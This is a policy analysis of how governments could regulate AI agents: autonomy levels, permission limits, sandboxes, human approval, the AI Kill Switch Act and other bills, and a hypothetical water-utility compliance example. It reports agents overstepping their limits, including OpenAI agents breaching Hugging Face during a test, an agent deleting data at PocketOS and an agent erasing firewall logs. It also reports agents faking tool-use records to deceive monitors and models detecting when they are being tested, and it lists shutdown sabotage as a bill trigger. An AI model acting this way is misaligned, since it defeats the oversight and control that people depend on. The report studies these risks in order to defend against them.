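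But the statement can only include what officials know, so an agency would still have to test the agent. The top level is also very broad. It covers both an agent that sends routine emails to the public without review and one that changes code on a sensitive network. Agencies would probably either test the email agent far too heavily or gradually weaken the tests for every agent at that level.

#### Permissions before intelligence

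In Common Dreams, Tsipursky makes a broader version of the argument to Congress. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition. He sympathises with the aim, but thinks Congress should first regulate the powers that agents already have, such as running code, deploying software and spending money. Congress can regulate these powers without deciding whether a model is "superintelligent".

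Rules about permissions should also last longer than rules about test scores, because models keep improving but the actions that need permission, such as payments, stay the same. *Mind The Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It criticises regulators for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and argues that they should examine the developer's decisions about which functions an agent can call, which interfaces it can use and how its sandbox restricts it. This independent support is useful because Tsipursky wrote both of the opinion articles.

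The same permission can be much more dangerous when a more capable model has it. A weak model with internet access can read web pages and fill in forms. According to FedScoop, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could use limited permissions to gain much broader ones.

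Tsipursky partly accepts this, because he also wants evaluators to check whether agents seek greater privileges, hide what they do or keep going after a task changes. His argument is a convincing reason to regulate permissions first, but it does not show that Congress can ignore capability. A sensible law might allow less access to a model that has shown it can break out of a typical sandbox.

#### Autonomy earned through a record

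Operators could also relax approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. In the Singapore Consensus section on managing agent risks, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". They advise developers to base an agent's level of autonomy on performance data instead of fixing it permanently.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages in which an agent first gives advice, then works jointly with people, then does limited tasks under human review, and finally operates more freely within set policies. They illustrate the stages with an agent that answers customers' emails, but did not test the approach in practice. *ARC* is more specific about the evidence, requiring more supervised hours and fewer human interventions for each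 higher level.

This resembles how hospitals treat junior doctors and has similar advantages. An agent's freedom depends on evidence, operators have a reason to keep good records, and reviewers can stop reading the kinds of request that have proved safe. It is probably the fairest approach for routine work, where an agent can build up a long record quickly and no single mistake is very harmful.

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out by testing. If an agent completes *n* similar tasks without a failure, a company can be about 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a payments agent fails less than once in 100,000 payments, the company would need about 300,000 payments without a failure. At 400 payments a day, that would take about two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

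A low intervention rate can also result from poor review. Suppose an agent makes 40 harmful requests in a month. Reviewers who catch 75% of them will intervene 30 times, while tired reviewers who catch 5% will intervene twice, making the same agent appear 15 times safer. A regulator should therefore not accept a falling intervention rate as proof of reliability unless the operator also measures how many errors its reviewers miss, for example by planting test errors.

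#### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out the highest level of autonomy. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. All four worked at Hugging Face when they wrote the paper, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

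Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it creates new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues examined how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They found that the risks grow, as do some benefits, such as more help for users, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

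Their best argument is that less autonomous agents are easier to secure. At the lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way to take those actions that no developer foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only people checking other warning systems discovered the mistake. A ban would preserve such human checks without requiring a regulator to judge each use separately.

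The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" makes the ban's scope unclear. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, as their customers want them to. If a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint, the ban permits any coding agent inside one and is much the same as a sandbox requirement. If it doesn't count, the ban would outlaw a popular kind of product. The paper's summary of the levels adds to the uncertainty because it describes the top level as creating and running new code, without mentioning constraints.

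Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers want full autonomy, either to understand human intelligence or because they expect it in artificial general intelligence, which might help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. That seems right, but this is a much weaker requirement than banning agents from writing unforeseen code. A legislature that wanted a ban would do better to prohibit specific combinations, such as an agent that can run new code on a live control network with no limits outside the agent's control.

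### Hard cases

#### An agent whose level changes during a task

A coding agent might plan a repair with an engineer for ten minutes, work alone for three hours and then ask permission to release its changes. Under SAE's approach, its level would change each time. Those levels would describe the work accurately, but the developer could not use them to determine which duties to meet before selling the agent. A certificate works better because it sets a maximum level, and the agent can operate below it at any time. The authority ladder could work similarly if an agent's step depended on the widest access it might have at any point.

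An agent can also change gradually without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that stores memories and takes in new information may stop behaving as it did when its operator approved it. They recommend monitoring that runs independently of the agent and saved copies of its memory, so that the operator can restore an earlier state. The level first assigned to an agent might no longer fit after such a change, so a law based on levels would need to require regular retesting even if the developer had not altered the agent.

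#### Low-level agents that add up to a high-level one

Suppose a manufacturer divides its payments work among three agents. One updates suppliers' records and another sends payments, both only on command. The third, a manager agent, consults the finance director about priorities each morning and then commands the other two for the rest of the day. Considered separately, the first two agents are at L1 and the manager is at L3, but together they can change a supplier's account number and send €48,000 to the new account without any person knowing.

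This is possible because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent. Their definition helps engineers who design groups of agents, but a law should count only people as users and rate the group by what it does without human involvement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* assigns its highest level to any agent that can delegate authority to others, which is a cruder solution. The manager agent would then face the strictest rules even if it delegated only trivial work, but an inspector could easily tell that the rules applied.

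Someone also has to be responsible for the group of agents, and Bengio and colleagues assign that responsibility to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. They note that Anthropic's service for running agents limits how far agents can pass work on to other agents and how many can run at once. These limits help when one company controls the whole group. If the agents belong to several companies, each company might see only part of what the group does.

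#### A user who switches approvals off

Many users of coding agents turn off some or all permission prompts, so an agent sold at L4 can run close to L5. Under SAE's approach, its level would not change, because the developer still intended the user to approve its actions. That would make the level almost useless as a safeguard. A certificate could become void when the user changed the setting, but the user might not care, and other people would still be exposed to the agent.

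It would be better to reduce an agent's authority as its autonomy rises. Switching off approvals could automatically confine the agent to a sandbox with no live credentials and a short list of websites. The user would still avoid the prompts, and the agent could do less damage. Restoring its access to live systems would turn approvals back on. A determined user with their own harness could still bypass these limits.

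#### A good record from easier work

Suppose a payments agent makes 100,000 payments, almost all of them to suppliers the company has paid for years. Only 100 go to recently changed account numbers, and the agent wrongly pays a fraudster in 1 of every 500 such cases, on average. It has about an 82% chance of handling all 100 without a mistake (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). If the company trusts that record and moves the agent to a department that handles 10,000 changed accounts a year, it should expect about 20 fraudulent payments a year.

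Anthropic's vending machine had a similar problem when it did well in the company's own offices and then lost money among journalists. An agent's supervised work also doesn't always predict its unsupervised work, because some models can detect when people are testing them. Attackers may also ignore an agent until its operator trusts it with enough authority to make it worth attacking.

A record should therefore count only for the same model, the same permissions and similar work. After a major change, the operator could start again with close supervision, or test the agent on difficult cases it has rarely met. But under a strict rule, an agent whose developer updates its model every few months would have its record reset each time. Few such agents would reach 300,000 clean payments, so their operators would have to rely mainly on firm limits on the agent's authority, which don't depend on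 predicting its behavior.

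## What governments have required, recommended and proposed

Governments have mostly issued advice on AI agents. The most detailed guidance is voluntary and recommends isolation, human approval and ways to stop an agent. The American bills with the largest penalties deal mainly with shutting models down, and none had become law by early December 2026.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is for developers, vendors and operators of agents, including operators of critical infrastructure. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

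This is stricter than most proposals for human approval, because it would keep agents out of high-stakes work altogether. But the agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they explain at length how to control agents that can take high-impact actions. That is realistic, but the document would be an awkward legal standard, because an operator could follow dozens of its recommendations while ignoring the most important one.

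The agencies want operators to isolate agents "where possible" and to keep high-risk agents apart from other systems so that a failure does less damage. To make this a requirement, a regulator would have to replace "where possible" with a condition an inspector could check. The agencies recommend sandboxes mainly for testing an agent before it goes live and for restricting it early in its deployment. The operator can then expand the agent's access if regular evaluations go well. The agencies also recommend that credentials expire when a job is finished.

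The agencies base the need for human approval on the action rather than the sector. They advise operators to rate actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to block high-impact ones until a person approves them. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The designer or operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This matters because an agent that misunderstands its situation, as PocketOS's agent did, will also misjudge whether it needs approval. However, the agencies don't limit how many requests one person handles, so an operator could follow this advice and still overwhelm its reviewers.

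One of the document's scenarios shows how isolation and approval can support each other. A company gives an agent wide access to its devices so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, records that could reveal an intrusion. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee is not privileged IT staff. Two of the recommended controls could each have prevented this. An agent without write access to the logs could not have deleted them, and a rule holding such requests for a person's approval would probably have exposed the employee.

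The agencies treat shutdown as one part of being able to interrupt an agent and recover. Staff should be able to watch a task and stop it. An uncertain agent should stop by default and refer the problem to a person, and unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce its permissions. Operators should also be able to restore an earlier working version. Most mistakes involve a single wrong action by one agent, so these measures are more useful for everyday mistakes than a switch that turns off a whole model.

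The agencies also concede that current methods of evaluating agents can miss critical security problems, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". If they are right, a regulator could enforce specific limits, such as a blocked connection or an expired credential, but would struggle to enforce a performance standard, such as a general duty to keep agents secure.

### Singapore, Australia, China and Britain

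Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is also voluntary. Much like the Five Eyes advice, it recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before it starts work and choose checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. Australia has a separate standard for agents in government, but its private operators have only the Five Eyes advice.

China has gone further, but mainly within the state. In March 2026 it restricted state bodies' use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. A government can impose such a restriction quickly because it controls the offices, but a rule about one product doesn't cover other products with the same permissions. China issued guidelines on agents in May, and there is also a proposal for a sandbox service platform. If the platform offered ready-made isolation, it could help small firms that lack the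 staff to build their own.

Britain relies on developers to voluntarily give AISI, the government's testing body, access to advanced models. This arrangement does not require banks or hospitals to isolate their AI agents or have a person approve the agents' actions.

Supporters of a statutory basis for the tests can argue that a company might stop cooperating just when a bad result threatened a profitable release. With voluntary tests, though, willing companies may share more than a law could compel, and AISI can change its tests without waiting for Parliament. A power to compel tests that AISI used only when a company refused would keep most of these advantages. But even compulsory tests of models would reveal little about the permissions a customer later gives an agent, which were the main problem at PocketOS.

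### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the American government its most direct power over a dangerous AI system, although the company would carry out the order, as Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, points out. The bill does not require companies to isolate agents or to have a person approve their actions.

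#### Companies and models covered

An AI system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to outsiders through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A very large company that built its harness around someone else's model could be covered, but a customer like PocketOS would not be.

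The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Regular updates would be necessary because a threshold in dollars becomes outdated quickly. For example, if computing prices halved, a model that costs $150 million in computing to develop today would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill, even though it would be just as capable.

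#### What counts as an incident

The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
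- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's examples of loss of control include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation and subverting a monitor. Another example is a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it would need to copy itself.

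Only the trigger for deaths and economic damage requires serious harm, and the other triggers are very broad. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked records of their tool use. If agents did this in ordinary use to deceive a monitor, each case might count as an incident. Reports of minor deception would give the government useful early warnings, but companies might have to file thousands of them. The bill would also give officials a lot of discretion, since even a minor incident could justify an order. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate.

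#### From incident to appeal

The process would work as follows:

1. The company reports an incident to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, decides whether a covered incident has occurred. The secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not have to wait for the company's report.
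3. The secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, such as suspending particular accounts, cutting off all users, stopping the model from producing output or shutting it down.
4. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies affected users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify this, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises, and the secretary reports to Congress.
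5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Anadolu says the company might first slow the model down or disable one capability, then suspend the model, and shut it down only as a last resort. The company might also move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. However, the bill only requires the department to consider including these intermediate steps in its rules.

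Shutting down a model completely can itself do harm. If hundreds of hospitals use agents built on it, those agents would all stop at once. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and every covered company would at least have to be able to suspend individual accounts. But unless the rules required additional intermediate controls, officials might have few good options between suspending one customer and cutting off everyone.

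#### Penalties and the 30-day exception

A company that violated the bill could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency-order provisions. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. A company earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, would lose at most a fifth of its revenue to the penalty, and might accept that for a few days while it went to court. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue for a court order, which would probably be a stronger threat to a company of that size.

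The bill has an odd exception for violations caused by technical defects, which don't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the mechanism within a month. The bill also doesn't explicitly require companies to test the mechanism beforehand, although the department might be able to add this in its rules. Requiring regular drills would make the bill much stronger, since a company may otherwise not discover that the mechanism is broken until an emergency.

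A smaller flaw is that companies might have to comply with the department's binding rules on shutdown before they receive its voluntary standards on how to do so. The rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the standards are not due until 180 days after.

#### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026), so the breach did not originally prompt the bill. But Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they announced the bill, so it is reasonable to ask whether the bill would have applied to it.

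An incident can trigger the emergency power only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill during the breach, and Fox News concludes that the breach would probably not trigger the power under the current wording.

The government could counter that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents were no longer in one when they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test continued until someone stopped it. The courts could reasonably accept either view, which is a serious defect in a law for emergencies.

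Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies another possible gap, because the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. This criticism is weaker, since the bill uses offering the technology to outsiders to define a covered company, not a covered system. OpenAI could therefore qualify because of the models it sells, and its duties might then extend to an expensive model that it keeps for itself. Anadolu also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach alongside the more advanced model still in internal testing.

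There is good reason to exempt some testing, because developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it and might run fewer tests if every bad result could lead to a federal order. But that reason does not justify exempting harm to people outside the test. Congress could close the gap by ending the exemption as soon as an agent reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

Even without the exemption, the bill would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI discovered its full extent only after an alert on 19 July, when the attack was over, and the bill does not require the monitoring that might have revealed the agents' behaviour in time to stop them. OpenAI would have had 15 days from that date to file a report, so it could have waited until 3 August to inform the government.

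### Other federal proposals

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more concerned with noticing agents in the first place. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish guidance to help organisations:

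- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems;
- verify who built and operates each agent;
- monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

The sponsors argue that employees and vendors often introduce agents without the organisation's knowledge. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors consider this especially serious in hospitals, utilities and government agencies. An inventory seems a sensible first step, because an operator cannot isolate an agent it doesn't know about.

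Only federal agencies and contractors would have to build the bill's safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Other organisations could ignore the guidance, so Gottheimer exaggerated when he told reporters that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The bill might still have a wider effect if large contractors found it easier to use the same controls for all their customers. The sponsors' summary emphasises the power to withdraw an agent's access and does not mention mandatory sandboxes or approval of individual actions. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, security companies that could profit from selling the necessary tools.

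The bill's status was also unclear in September. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, focuses on outside assessment of developers. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both original training and later modifications (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Unlike the Kill Switch Act's threshold, this one does not change with the price of computing, but it could miss a capable model that its developer trained more efficiently. WLRN reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess the companies' practices.

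The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as present or impending. The government could therefore act before an incident, which it couldn't do under the Kill Switch Act. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. This protects companies better than the Kill Switch Act, under which a request for reconsideration fails if the secretary doesn't answer. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

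The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to explain how this exclusive power fits with the power it had given Homeland Security. Otherwise, a company could use the first days of an emergency to dispute which department was in charge.

Anthropic's draft bill sets the threshold for blocking a model at $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, much higher than the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million or 10 deaths. But Anthropic's threshold applies to foreseeable harm, while the Kill Switch Act's applies to harm that has already happened.

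Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Officials might decide that the word covers sandboxes and human approval, but companies could not know this in advance.

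### The Trump administration's position

President Trump has given other reasons for opposing new rules besides his claim that existing law is enough. In a social media post in September, he suggested that strong regulation could drive the industry into bankruptcy, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. He also sees the industry as critical to international competition and the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

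Existing law covers fraud and deliberate hacking reasonably well, but it fits the July incidents less well. American computer crime law mainly punishes people who intentionally access a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors and courts also tend to act after the damage is done, whereas a sandbox rule is meant to prevent it.

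Although Lawler wants standards for agents, he told reporters that if the United States slows down while others speed up, "We get someone else's AI." This argument about competition works better against pausing development than against containing agents. Requiring narrow credentials, for example, would not stop a company from training a better model. China, America's main competitor, has also restricted OpenClaw, which suggests that it does not see every limit on agents as a disadvantage. The argument is stronger against broad approval requirements, which could make agents slower and more expensive to use in thousands of businesses.

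The administration has opposed much milder duties as well. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill would not have limited what an agent could do. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Congress has not passed a national law, although one possible defense of the White House's opposition is that companies would find a single national law easier to follow than 50 state laws.

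In September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP, it leaves open the possibility of future regulation but relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An outside auditor might find a broken sandbox that the company had missed, but a company that ignored its auditor would face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. The hospitals, banks and utilities that use these companies' models did not sign it, though they make many of the decisions about an agent's authority.

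### Congress after the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections made federal legislation more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. He wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ended, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January.

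Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, stricter state laws would remain in force. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

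On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law could include. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and shutdown capability. AP did not list a general duty to use sandboxes or human approval, though safety standards could eventually include either. Lawmakers had also not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws.

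The biggest obstacle is a possible presidential veto. To override one, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat's support, a bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans are sympathetic. Moran, for example, will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety that already has more than two dozen members in the House. But a bill with enough Republican support to survive a veto would probably be narrower than many Democrats want.

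Public opinion may help the sponsors. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, though people who think so do not necessarily agree on a rule for agents.

### Advice and enforceable rules

The following table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | Who it covers | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
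| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Isolation where possible, approval before high-impact actions, interruption and rollback |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | Organisations that use agents | Limits on tools and data, approval at chosen checkpoints |
| China's OpenClaw restrictions | Government restriction | State bodies | Limits on the use of one product |
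| British model testing | Voluntary | Developers that agree to take part | Tests of models, with no duties on operators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six technology companies | Internal and external safety audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Companies with very large AI revenues | Shutdown capability and emergency orders, with no duty to isolate agents or approve actions |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed bill | Federal agencies and contractors, with guidance for others | Inventory, identity checks, monitoring and revocable access |
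| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Developers of the most advanced models | Independent assessment, incident reports and emergency restrictions |
| EU AI Act's oversight duties | Law, but not in effect until December 2027 at the earliest | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Ability to intervene and stop a system, with prior approval only for some biometric matches |

Of these measures, China's restrictions come closest to an enforceable limit on agents today, but they apply only within the Chinese state. Private companies already face binding rules, such as the SEC's controls on automated trading and California's law on insurers' medical decisions, but these are much narrower. The SANDBOX Act could weaken some future rules, because it would let companies apply for waivers from federal agencies' requirements.

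The measures with the most legal force tend to apply too late to prevent an incident. Isolation and narrow credentials would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but they appear mostly in guidance. The Kill Switch Act has penalties of up to $20 million a day, but its emergency power begins only after an incident has occurred, and no official could have issued an order in the nine seconds the deletion took.

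Governments could make parts of the guidance binding without a major new law. A ministry could write the Five Eyes list of actions that need approval into its contracts, and a regulator with the necessary powers could write it into the licences of banks or power companies. Either would first have to replace phrases such as "high impact" and "where possible" with requirements that an operator could follow and an inspector could test.

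## What compliance would take, with a water utility as the example

Suppose a utility that supplies drinking water to 60,000 people buys an AI agent for its treatment plant. The agent reads the plant's sensors, orders chemicals and proposes changes to the chlorine dose. A new law requires the utility to isolate the agent, have a person approve its high-impact actions and prove to an inspector that it does both. The utility, law, doses, prices and alarm times in this example are imaginary and are not a guide to treating water.

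The closest existing advice is CISA's voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, publicized it a day after publication in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). A utility that followed the guidance would already have done much of the work of complying, but nobody would have checked that work.

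### Listing the agent's authority

The utility first lists everything the agent can reach. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue an AI system's keys, its service accounts (accounts that belong to software instead of a person) and its delegation tokens, which let one program act for another. This agent has a feed of sensor readings, an account with the chemical supplier with a $15,000 limit on each order, and a mailbox for delivery notices. If other company accounts use the mailbox's address to reset forgotten passwords, the agent can get into those accounts as well.

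CISA also wants operators to record which other components rely on the AI. If the delivery schedule depends on the agent's forecasts, the utility needs to know that before it switches the agent off.

It's better for an inspector to start from the live credentials in the utility's and the supplier's systems and look for each one on the list, because that can reveal a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS. Confirming that each entry on the list exists would reveal little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommend that operators keep a register of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't on it.

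The agencies describe a procurement agent much like this one. To save time, a company gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. The utility should therefore redo the inventory whenever it adds a tool, and the inspector can compare the date of the last inventory with the date of the last change.

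### Sorting its actions by impact

The utility next decides what each action could do at worst:

| Action | Worst plausible result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensor data | Someone steals operating data | No approval |
| Reorder a usual chemical from the usual supplier | Wasted money | No approval, but a monthly spending cap |
| Order a new chemical or use a new supplier | The wrong substance reaches the plant | The plant chemist approves |
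| Propose a new chlorine dose | The proposal misleads the operator | The operator decides and enters the dose |
| Change an alarm setting or its own permissions | A fault goes unnoticed | The agent has no access |

Two orders placed through the same account can need different rules, so classifying the account isn't enough for the utility. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, makes this point about purchasing agents, which may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.

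The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that how much autonomy a company gives an agent should depend on how easily the agent's actions can be undone. That works well for the orders, since the utility can usually return a delivery. By the same standard, the dose needs a stricter rule because the utility can't recall water that people have drunk.

The table does not cover the serious harm the agent could do by failing to order chlorine. An approval rule cannot prevent this, because there is no action to approve. A simple alarm on the storage tank, outside the agent's control, would cover this case.

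The inspector can ask for the written reasons behind each classification, then check whether the software applied the right rule to 50 recent orders. Processing an order from a new supplier as if it came from a "usual" one would be a clear violation.

### Isolating it from the control system

The controllers that run the dosing pumps are on their own network. Every minute, that network sends a copy of the sensor readings to a separate server, where the agent reads them. CISA recommends this one-way arrangement, which also denies attackers a route to the pumps. The agent runs in a sandbox that can contact only the data server, its mailbox and the supplier's ordering site. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions, the agent might propose a dangerous dose, but it cannot send that dose to a pump.

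An inspector can read the network rules, but a live test is more convincing. A technician tries to send a harmless command from the agent's machine to a spare controller. The network should block the command and log the attempt.

Many products come with a remote maintenance connection for the vendor, so a utility that has isolated its agent could still have the vendor's software on the control network. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can run on their premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to disable its AI features. The inspector should ask both the utility and the vendor to list every connection.

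Isolating the agent does not stop an operator from accepting a bad proposal. The operator types in each new dose by hand, so if the agent invents a reading and the operator believes it, the pump can still deliver the wrong dose.

### Who approves a dose

The shift operator therefore needs information that didn't come from the agent. The approval screen shows the current dose, the proposed dose and a reading from a second sensor that the agent does not use. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against independent sources like this, including their own senses. For an unusually large change, the operator also has to phone the plant chemist.

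The operator can't do this well if the agent constantly asks for small adjustments. A proposal every five minutes would mean 144 in a 12-hour shift, enough to cause the approval fatigue seen in Claude Code's users. The utility could tell the agent to propose a change only when it would alter the dose by at least 5%, which might cut the number to six.

For the most serious actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval as well as agreement between several agents. That agreement is a weaker safeguard if the agents all use the same model.

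Much of the evidence for this step comes from comparing the log with the staff roster. If the log shows the chemist approving a change at 3 a.m. on a night she wasn't working, someone else was probably using her password. The inspector can also check how long each decision took, how often operators refused a change, and whether they caught any errors the utility planted.

### Logs that the agent cannot edit

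The log should record each proposal, the readings behind it, the person's decision and what the pump then did. CISA wants the AI to have its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell who did what. The agent should have no write access to the log.

The log from the agent's own software needs checking against other records, even if nobody has falsified it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the records of the systems it acted on. The inspector would compare the agent's log with the supplier's order history and the pump controller's record. An order that appears only in the supplier's history would be a serious finding.

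Good records matter more for AI than for ordinary software because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to repeat a failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a workshop run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

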